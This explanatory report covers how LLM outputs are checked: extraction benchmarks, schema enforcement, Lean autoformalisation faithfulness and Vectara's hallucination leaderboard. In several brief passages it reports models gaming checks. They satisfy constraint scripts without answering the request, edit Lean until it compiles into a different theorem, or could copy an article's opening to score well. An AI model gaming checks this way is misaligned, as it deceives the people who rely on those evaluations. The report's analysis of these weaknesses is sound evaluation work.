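|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 85% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 68% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 28% |

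On text, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its answers matched the reference completely.

Some of the mismatches are harmless. For example, one model scored 0 for writing "First of December" instead of "December 1st". Others are real errors, such as the answer "25 to 35" for a target market of people aged "15 to 35 years", which also scored 0. Singh and colleagues give examples of both kinds but don't report how common each is. Rewording probably lowers the audio score most, because many of the questions about meetings ask for decisions and tasks, which people can phrase in many ways.

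The benchmark also has a softer score, which Singh and colleagues call faithfulness, although it measures word overlap between a value and the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 46.4% on audio. Like ROUGE-L, this score can rank an error above a rewording. By the same formula, the wrong age range scores 0.57 and the reworded but correct date only 0.40.

Length is another likely reason for the low audio score, since the meeting transcripts average 7,373 tokens, compared with 919 for the Wikipedia passages. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop on 370 business documents, where each field has one expected value. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those over 50 pages. Models often stopped before the end of a long list, leaving valid JSON with missing rows.

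High scores on long documents are possible. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus scored 94.4% on them and 95.6% across all documents. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 93.6% across all documents. LlamaExtract is made by the company that built the benchmark, so its first place deserves some caution.

### Valid orders that a restaurant should refuse

When a program acts on the record immediately, a wrong value can do harm before anyone sees it. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tests this with 300 synthetic restaurant orders. The model reads a customer's request and a small menu, then returns the items, any allergies or dietary needs, and a status of accepted, needs clarification or rejected for safety.

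Semantic success requires the right status and an exact record of the customer's allergies and dietary needs. If the order is acceptable, the items, quantities, sizes and changes must also match the reference exactly. If the order is not acceptable, the list of items must be empty.

An unsafe acceptance occurs when the model accepts an order that conflicts with an allergy or diet or includes something the restaurant doesn't offer. One customer wrote, "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, accepted the order in valid JSON.

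Li ran each model twice, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it as well. Each cell shows the two results in that order.

| Model | Schema-valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
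| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

Semantic success is a strict measure, and many failures are less serious than the satay noodles. With enforcement, GPT-OSS 120B failed about 19 of the 30 orders that conflicted with a diet. But it chose the wrong status for only 4 of all 300 orders, so at least 15 of those 19 failures had the right status but incorrect items or dietary needs. Li also used a single prompt and a deliberately tiny menu, so the figures don't predict error rates in a real restaurant.

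Li recommends that a second program check each order against the menu and safety rules before the order is acted on. This check would block the order for satay noodles if the model had recorded the peanut allergy. If the model had left the allergy out, the program would find no conflict, and only a grader who read the customer's message could catch the mistake. Across the four models, 4.7% of the outputs with enforcement had an error in recording allergens.

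### Whether enforcing a schema makes values worse

In Li's study, enforcement made little difference to semantic success. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found larger losses in three very small models (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on short synthetic problems, such as two-step arithmetic. Enforcing a schema that held only the answer raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

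The practical loss was smaller, because many of the correct answers without enforcement were in JSON that a program could not use. Without enforcement, only 12.0% of outputs were both correct and usable, compared with 11.0% with it. Enforcement made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate but lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, from 39.0% to 23.7%.

Ray's clearest case is a calendar task in which Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into JSON. Every output was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share with correct details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. For a request to schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model gave the duration as 180 minutes, which passes because the schema requires only a whole number of at least 1.

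Blocking invalid tokens cannot by itself explain this drop, because if a model's output is already valid, the grammar allows every token in it. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that, with the prompt and any prior reasoning fixed, constrained decoding cannot make a correct answer less likely as long as the grammar allows that answer exactly as written. The software may have imposed requirements that the schema did not, such as a fixed order of fields or different spacing, and pushed the model away from its usual way of writing. Ray does not identify the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which of two decoding engines enforced the schema.

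Other evidence also points to the surrounding software. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran one model on the same tasks and schemas through six Python set-ups. Three had near-perfect validity and average quality scores of 0.91 to 0.94, while the other three did much worse on both.

Tests on larger models disagree about where the loss comes from:

- Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the prompt and output format were the same, constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy.
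- Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that asking six open models for a format cost 3.9 percentage points on average, and that enforcing it cost another 1.6. Three of the four closed models they tested were slightly more accurate on average with enforced JSON than with free text.
- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON cost little, but enforcing a grammar cost 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

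A large loss therefore seems mainly a risk for small or older open models. Developers can measure the loss by running the same inputs with and without enforcement. Models often do better when they solve the problem in free text and then convert the answer to JSON. In a smaller test by Ray, this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when the model had to write the answer directly into the schema.

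Most of these tests involve solving problems, whereas extraction mostly requires finding values already in the source. When Singh and colleagues enforced the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Almost all of the largest gain came from fewer invalid outputs. Among valid outputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was about 28% both with and without enforcement.

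In LLMStructBench, enforcing a schema that was already in the prompt cut complete failures from 1,597 to 18, while mistakes, mostly wrong values, rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Mistakes rose partly because an output that fails completely has no values to mark wrong. But fully correct outputs also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646, so enforcement replaced many failures that a script could detect with errors that a schema check would miss.

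### When a script can check the values

The benchmarks above can use a script to detect wrong values because their makers already had the right ones. Zhang and colleagues obtained theirs in three ways. For ordinary documents, they accepted values on which several extraction systems agreed and had a reviewer settle disputes caused by model errors. For scanned forms, a person checked every field. For very long lists, they chose the values first and generated the documents from them. Their script converts dates to one format and removes extra spaces, then requires an exact match for nearly everything else.

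Exact matching is unreliable for fields with many acceptable wordings. Ray's calendar schema requires a title for each meeting, but the script that checks the result compares only the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. "Call with Leo" and "Meeting with Leo" could both be good titles.

LLMStructBench does score free text, such as the description of Tanaka's problem, by counting how many characters differ from the reference. Its main accuracy score gives full credit if at most a tenth of them differ. Changing "unable" to "able" in "unable to access the shared drives due to a permission error" removes only two of the 60 characters, so the description would still earn full credit even though its meaning is reversed. A faithful description in different words could lose most of the credit.

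A new document usually has no reference values, since a company that already had them would not need to extract them. A script that searches the source for each value, like the number check for the drug-trial summaries, would catch the 180-minute meeting but not an invoice's issue date entered as its due date. Zhang and colleagues also ask systems to mark where on the page each value came from, which saves a reviewer from searching the whole document. The reviewer must still read that part of the page to decide whether the value belongs in the field. Once a person has done this for a sample of documents, a script can compare the next model's output with the confirmed values.

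## Formal mathematics: a statement that compiles but says something else

Proof checkers are the strongest scripted checks in use, as they can confirm that a theorem holds in infinitely many cases. Lean is a proof checker and a programming language in which theorems and proofs are code. Its main library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and proved results. Lean can check only code, so a person or a model must first translate the theorem from English. When a model does this, researchers call the task autoformalisation. The English theorem is the source, and the Lean statement is the output.

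### From an English theorem to a checked proof

Suppose the source is "For every natural number n, n − 1 is less than n." Four steps lead from this sentence to a checked proof:

1. A person or model writes the statement in Lean: `theorem pred_lt (n : ℕ) : n - 1 < n := by sorry`. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean, and `sorry` marks a missing proof.
2. Lean checks the types. It rejects unknown names and meaningless expressions, such as a comparison between a number and a set. A statement without such errors compiles, as this one does.
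3. A person or model replaces `sorry` with a proof.
4. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, verifies every step.

A formal statement that passes the last step is certain, unless the kernel has a bug. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures by Adamczewski and Bloom, also guards against cheating with a program called Comparator. It accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition it relies on match a trusted copy exactly and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. A model therefore can't make a conjecture trivial by redefining one of its terms. But Comparator can't check whether the trusted copy expresses the intended conjecture. Where no Lean version existed, a model wrote one and Bloom, a mathematician, checked it against the original problem.

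Checking the statement about n − 1 takes such a reader. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. At n = 0, the statement becomes 0 < 0, which is false, so it compiles but can't be proved. Someone thinking of ordinary subtraction, where 0 − 1 is −1, may think it is obviously true. Writing `(n : ℤ) - 1 < n`, which does the subtraction in the integers, restores the intended meaning.

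Someone may notice an unprovable statement when every attempt to prove it fails, but the same rule can also make a false claim provable. In ordinary arithmetic, n − (n + 1) is −1, but Lean accepts a proof that it equals 0 for every natural number n.

### Common faults in formal statements

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates a missing condition with the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, compact means closed and bounded, so the empty set counts as compact, but a function on it has no maximum. The paper therefore treats a Lean version as faithful only if it requires the set to be nonempty. The English sentence omits this condition because readers supply it themselves, so a word-for-word translation into Lean omits it too.

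Swapping the quantifiers can make the same theorem trivial. The correct version requires one point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. The swapped version requires only that each y have some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), and x = y always works. It therefore holds even if the function is not continuous or the set is not compact.

Contradictory assumptions make anything provable. Suppose a translator takes the claim "every negative integer has a positive square" and declares n a natural number with n < 0. No such n exists, so Lean accepts a proof that n² is positive, but it would also accept a proof that n equals 7.

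*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 statements that did not capture the intended mathematics.

| Type of error | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes what a limit applies to |
| Semantic | 103 | A growth bound must also hold at n = 0, where it fails |
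| Misrepresentation | 140 | A wrong quantifier or a missing condition |
| Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for large N" but does not say so |
| Reporting | 15 | "At most" disappears as later texts repeat the problem |
| Mathematical | 1 | The published problem lacks a condition and is trivial |

Of the 291 errors, 252 were syntactic, semantic or misrepresentation errors, which arose in translation. In the other 39 cases, the English text left something unstated or was itself wrong.

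### Open problems that turned out easier than intended

The one mathematical error in the table comes from Problem 728 of Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician whose problems Bloom collects on a website. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, as Quanta Magazine reports. Problem 728 asked whether, for all positive ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that:

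- a and b are both greater than εn
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!
- a + b > n + C log n

For any ε below 1, one can set a = b = n. The second condition then requires only that n! × n! divide itself, and the third holds once n is large enough. The Lean version matched the published wording, so the fault lay in the source. The corrected version considers only small ε and also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for any chosen C′ greater than C. The sum can then exceed n only slightly, so setting a = b = n no longer works in general. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, fully resolved the problem in January 2026, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), and a search found no earlier solution.

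Aristotle had also proved Problem 124 in November 2025. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the Lean statement before people got excited. Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions and that the AI had solved the easier one. The solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder version, from the original 1996 paper. Bloom accepted that Erdős had asked the question stated in Lean, but speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it. The Lean statement was therefore not clearly a translation error, but anyone who read only "Problem 124 solved" would have overestimated the result.

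In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine statements to seven problems and count four as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, one depended on how to read the word "density", one had only two of its three parts settled, and the agent had resolved only a variant of the last. Lean had checked every proof, so these qualifications concern only what the statements meant.

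### Asking a model to compare the meanings

One way to check a statement is back-translation, in which a model translates the Lean code into English and an LLM judge compares the result with the source. The judge doesn't need to read Lean, but the translation can hide the fault. For example, `n - 1 < n` becomes "n − 1 is less than n", which matches the source exactly.

A judge can also read the Lean code directly. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs the judge to interpret each statement as Lean does and to treat facts about the library as part of the language. Before giving a verdict of pass, fail or unknown, the judge must quote the part of the source that the statement expresses. A separate coverage score accounts for missing content.

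In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade Lean statements from 0 to 10. Their rule accepts a statement if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9. On 59 statements by Aristotle, the rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. LeanScorer, an earlier method that used DeepSeek-V3, agreed 45 times.

The 54 agreements include six outputs that did not compile and so needed no judge. Of the 53 that compiled, the reviewers considered six unfaithful, and the two judges passed two of those six. One of the two passed outputs was a borderline case that divided the reviewers. Six unfaithful outputs are too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

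### How far compile rates overstate faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues used their rule to compare systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. In the table, "confirmed errors" are statements that compiled, failed the rule and proved on review to be mistranslated. All figures are shares of the 227.

| System | Compiles | Accepted | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.1% |
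| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

For GPT-5.2 with tools, human reviewers confirmed the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the outputs of the other systems. Of 69 outputs that people had also labelled, 57 were unfaithful, and the AI review found 47 of them.

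The tools let GPT-5.2 search Mathlib, request drafts from another model and see Lean's error messages. Error messages alone raised the number of compiling statements from 54 to 203 and the number of accepted ones from 45 to 127, but they also raised the number that compiled and failed the rule from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing its code until it compiles can end up with a different theorem. Similarly, models trained on constraint scripts learned to satisfy the script without answering the request.

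In one source theorem, a certain kind of function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and turns every loop into one that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the Lean version, the condition about loops did not include the loop itself, so the condition was always true.

In another translation, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

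GPT-5.2 was the only judge of the statements from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and most of its rejections seem to have been mistakes. The AI review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 statements GPT-5.2 rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's statement and rejected the other's, although Lean could prove the two equivalent.

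Zhang and colleagues explain why this should happen as systems improve. Let *e* be the share of compiling statements that are unfaithful, *m* the judge's false-acceptance rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of rejections that are real errors is:

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

If a judge misses 10% of unfaithful statements and rejects 10% of faithful ones, 79% of its rejections are real errors when 30% of the statements are unfaithful, but only 8% are when 1% are unfaithful. An 11-point gap between the share of statements that compile and the share the judge accepts can therefore come from many bad translations or from an outdated judge. Nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newer models, so those models' true error rates could be higher than the table suggests.

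Harder material may also produce more errors. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of the statements a leading system produced from graduate-level analysis had changed in meaning.

### Proving two statements equivalent

If a trusted Lean version of the theorem already exists, a program can test whether a new version is equivalent to it. BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence) does this by trying to derive each statement from the other. In an example from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who introduced BEq in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, both statements mean that a group with an even number of elements has a non-identity element that is its own inverse. One expresses "even" as `Even (card G)`, the other as a remainder of 0 after division by 2. BEq assumes the first statement and derives the second by showing that a remainder of 0 means the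 number is even. It then derives the first from the second.

A language model writes these short proofs and may use only eleven of Lean's proof commands. Without some restriction, the test would accept any two proved theorems as equivalent. For example, "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" imply each other in formal logic, because a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion directly.

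On 200 expert-labelled pairs, BEq was right 90.5% of the time and never accepted a non-equivalent pair. All 19 errors were equivalent pairs that it failed to prove equivalent. Later tests found many more failures of this kind. Some of those tests were of BEq+, a version that replaces the language model with fixed proof strategies. For precision and recall in the table, a positive is a pair that the method accepts as equivalent.

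| Method | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | miniF2F, school competition problems | 98.6% | 45.8% |
| BEq | ProofNet, undergraduate mathematics | 98.8% | 32.8% |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| SemantEq-Eval | ProofNetVerif | 100% | 65.6% |

The BEq figures come from *ASSESS* (2025), where BEq's overall accuracy was only about 60%. On another set of miniF2F pairs, *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports 67.8% for BEq and 59.5% for accepting every statement that compiles. A rejection from BEq or BEq+ is weak evidence of a fault. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) notes that it may mean only that the proof search failed.

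The other two rows come from Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*. Their method allows only steps that rephrase, specialise or weaken a statement, and then checks whether the finished proof used the other statement. They also built a set of 100 non-equivalent pairs to exploit weaknesses in such tests. SemantEq-Eval accepted none of them, while BEq+ accepted 54, including all 18 in which one statement had an extra claim and all 4 with contradictory assumptions.

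A stronger prover makes the unrestricted test less reliable. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for any valid proof, it proved each statement from the other in 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. They rejected all 45 after inspecting the finished proofs.

People had marked 471 of the ProofNetVerif pairs in this test as faithful translations, and Li and colleagues changed 102 of those labels to non-equivalent. They rechecked 88 of the 102 because their own methods had not accepted the pair, which could favour those methods. With the original labels, SemantEq-Eval still had higher recall than BEq+ (51.4% against 48.8%). A more basic limit is that all these methods compare a statement with a Lean reference, not with the English source, so a statement that repeats a mistake in the reference passes.

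### Trained critics, expert review and test cases

A newly formalised problem has no reference Lean statement to compare with. One option is to train a model to compare Lean statements with their English sources. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) built such a critic in *CriticLean* and used it with Lean's compiler to select statements for a training set. An unfaithful statement that the critic misses can then end up in the training data. Li and colleagues point out that a translator trained against a grader that accepts unfaithful statements learns to write them.

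*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) calls review by people who know Lean and its library the most reliable method. But when three reviewers checked Aristotle's statements, each pair agreed on only 76% to 91% of them. Every contribution to *Formal Conjectures* needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, yet a later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were about as hard as intended or harder, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than the intended claim.

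The collection's maintainers therefore test statements the way programmers test code. Contributors prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as expected, and the collection now has 2,144 such tests. Automated provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the open problems. When one succeeds, it is usually because the statement is faulty. A prover would quickly refute the claim about n − 1 by trying n = 0. A person must still decide whether the error is in the source or the translation.

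### A faithful statement with a different proof

Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because the prover then cannot choose an easier theorem. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time uses a Lean statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*, with changes only to notation and similar details.

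OpenAI also published a written proof, and checking the Lean version does not check the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the two differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker and has a different proof. They say only that Lean has not confirmed the written proof, not that it is wrong.

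A simpler example shows how translating a proof into Lean can hide an error. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code compiled even though the submitted argument was wrong.

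## Vectara's leaderboard: summaries graded by a trained classifier

A summary of a news article has no trusted formal version that a program could compare it with, so checking it takes a grader that reads both the article and the summary. Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells software for building AI applications on customers' documents, has ranked language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, meaning content that the source contradicts or does not support. The grader, a classifier called HHEM, compares each summary only with its article, so the ranking measures faithfulness, although Vectara also describes it as a measure of factual accuracy. The ranking can be no more reliable than HHEM's classifications.

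### From word overlap to entailment

Researchers long scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures, including ROUGE-L, of how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, would give the swapped drug-trial summary a perfect score if the complete one were the reference. In their 2020 study of BBC summaries, Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE scores matched their annotators' judgments of faithfulness poorly and that entailment scores matched them better.

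Entailment classifiers usually learn from pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, which correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported claims. Given a source and a summary, the classifier estimates the probability that the source entails the summary, which can serve as a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. FactCC, SummaC and Google's True-NLI are early examples.

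A classifier that has learned from short pairs may cope badly with a whole document. SummaC therefore compares individual sentences, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, explain, while the later AlignScore compares larger chunks. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) One simple way to combine the sentence scores is to find the best support for each summary sentence and take the average:

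score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *e*(*s*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is a sentence of the source, *t*ⱼ is one of the *n* sentences of the summary, and *e* is the classifier's probability that *s*ᵢ entails *t*ⱼ.

Splitting the text can make a faithful summary look unfaithful. Suppose the source reads "The second group received a placebo. Of its 200 members, 38 improved." The summary "On placebo, 38 patients improved" follows only from the two sentences together, so its best score against either one may be low. Averaging can hide an unfaithful sentence, since nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.86.

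Long sources cause a different problem, because the classifier could mistake any extra sentence for support. If it makes this mistake with one unrelated sentence in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, it will find false support for an invented claim in 39% of 500-sentence sources. Reading only the start of the source doesn't solve this, since the classifier that Faujdar and Kadvani limited to 800 characters did little better than guessing.

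### How the leaderboard works

HHEM stands for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, after Simon Mark Hughes, who led its development. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has 110 million parameters, far fewer than most of the models it grades. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, write that its training data included RAGTruth, a set of model outputs with human labels, but they keep the other details confidential. According to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co, the leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3, a closed commercial version that may perform differently.

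The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test receives each article with the same prompt, which asks for a concise and factual summary.
2. HHEM compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles that the model summarised. This is the hallucination rate.
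4. Vectara also reports the answer rate, which is the share of all articles that the model summarised.

The answer rate is necessary because the prompt lets a model decline to summarise text that is unreadable or insufficient. Suppose a model would produce 100 unfaithful summaries of 1,000 articles, 60 of them from the 200 hardest articles. If it declines those 200, its hallucination rate falls from 10% to 5% (40 of 800), but its answer rate falls to 80%. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only models with answer rates of at least 95%.

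The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, which a script can check by counting words. It also includes the instruction "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A script can't check whether a summary follows that instruction, because that requires comparing the summary's content with the article's.

Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying the article. The length limit forbids copying all of it, but a model that copied the first fifth would keep to the limit and probably get a high score from HHEM, despite leaving out the rest. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, but whether a summary kept to the limit doesn't affect the hallucination rate or the answer rate.

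The ban on inference is stricter than faithfulness requires. A model that followed it literally would not write "20% of patients on the drug improved" in a summary of the drug trial, even though an accurate entailment classifier should accept that sentence.

### The November 2025 revision

The original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. By 2025, the best models' scores had bunched together near the top, so Vectara replaced the articles in November. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on ten subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a technical manual on how the voltages on a chip's pins control its startup.

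Rates rose, as Vectara had intended. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6% and did not make the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these in general ability. Vectara was still updating the leaderboard in May 2026.

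Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher for longer articles than for shorter ones. Longer articles could have higher rates even if each claim is no more likely to be unfaithful. Because the length limit is a percentage, a longer article allows a longer summary with more claims, and one unfaithful claim can be enough to make HHEM flag the whole summary. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unfaithful, 4.9% of summaries with five claims will contain at least one unfaithful claim, compared with 18.2% of those with 20 claims. HHEM may also make more mistakes on long articles.

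Vectara sells access to HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, so high hallucination rates help its sales. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by advertising both products. Outsiders can't check the individual verdicts because Vectara keeps the articles private to prevent developers from training models on them. However, some of the most damaging evidence about HHEM's accuracy comes from Vectara's own researchers.

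### Testing the grader on hard summaries

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared HHEM and other detectors with human labels. They ran the original leaderboard's summaries through five detectors: True-NLI, Google's TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as LLM judges. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of ten models' summaries, then removed passages that were garbled or needed specialist knowledge of sport. This left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

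Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked each suspect span of text and gave it one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts the content, or the content is neither supported by the passage nor true.
- **Benign:** the content is not in the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

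At least two annotators read each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements. After the discussions, their agreement on whether summaries were consistent with the passage or had unwanted content was 0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the discussions, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Even specialists working alone therefore missed hallucinations or disagreed about them, which limits how closely any detector can match the labels.

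Most detectors had a balanced accuracy only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give. HHEM-2.1, then the commercial version, reached 55.3% and HHEM-2.1-Open 52.0%. RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and here used GPT-4o to check them, did best at 62.3%. In a 2024 preprint with 660 summaries and fewer detectors, Bao and colleagues had written that even the best detectors were near 50%, although the top score there was 58%.

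For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent. This is partly because more than half of the summaries contained unwanted hallucinations.

These scores are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary summaries, because the way Bao and colleagues chose the sample almost guaranteed low scores. When five detectors split three to two on a summary, either three or two are right, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60% or 40%. On a set made up mostly of such summaries, the five detectors will average near 50% even if they are nearly always right on other summaries. This limit doesn't apply directly to detectors that weren't used to choose the sample, but HHEM-2.1 is closely related to one that was.

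FaithBench is still useful for comparing detectors on difficult cases and for finding the kinds of error they miss. Estimating their accuracy more generally requires summaries that were not selected for being hard to grade.

### Accuracy on other summaries

Tamber and colleagues also tested the detectors on three other datasets. AggreFact contains summaries by older, specialised models, RAGTruth includes summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent when the grader judged the whole summary and when it judged each claim separately. For FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues left out summaries labelled benign or questionable, which makes the task easier than in the original study.

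| Grader | Text judged at once | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | One claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | Whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | One claim | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 |

Outside FaithBench, HHEM-2.1-Open is clearly better than guessing but still makes many mistakes. Its score of 64.4% on RAGTruth is surprisingly low, given that it was trained on other examples from the same collection. GPT-4o is more accurate on all three datasets when both models judge whole summaries, though it is far larger and more expensive to run.

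Judging one claim at a time lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on these three datasets and had mixed effects on HHEM's. GPT-4o's prompts also differed between the two settings, so splitting summaries into claims may not be the only cause of its drop. HHEM's accuracy on FaithBench rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, which may be largely because the summaries were selected to be hard for HHEM to judge whole. The seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a detector designed to check single claims, had the highest average accuracy of the small trained models.

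Errors of this size can distort the gap between two models. Suppose a grader catches 60% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 2% of faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 79%. It would report a rate of 3.3% for a model whose true rate was 2.2%, and 13.6% for a model whose true rate was 20%. The ranking would be right, but the reported gap would be about 10 percentage points when the true gap was almost 18. If the grader's error rates also varied between models, the ranking could be wrong too.

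### FaithJudge: grading with annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge to make better use of the human labels. It is an LLM judge that decides whether a new summary of an article is faithful. Its prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, in which annotators have marked the hallucinated spans, the parts of the article they relate to, and how serious they are.

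Some FaithBench passages, for example, combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession to confuse the summariser. If an annotated summary credits one person with the other's career, and the annotators labelled this as unwanted, the example would show the judge this possible error before it grades the new summary.

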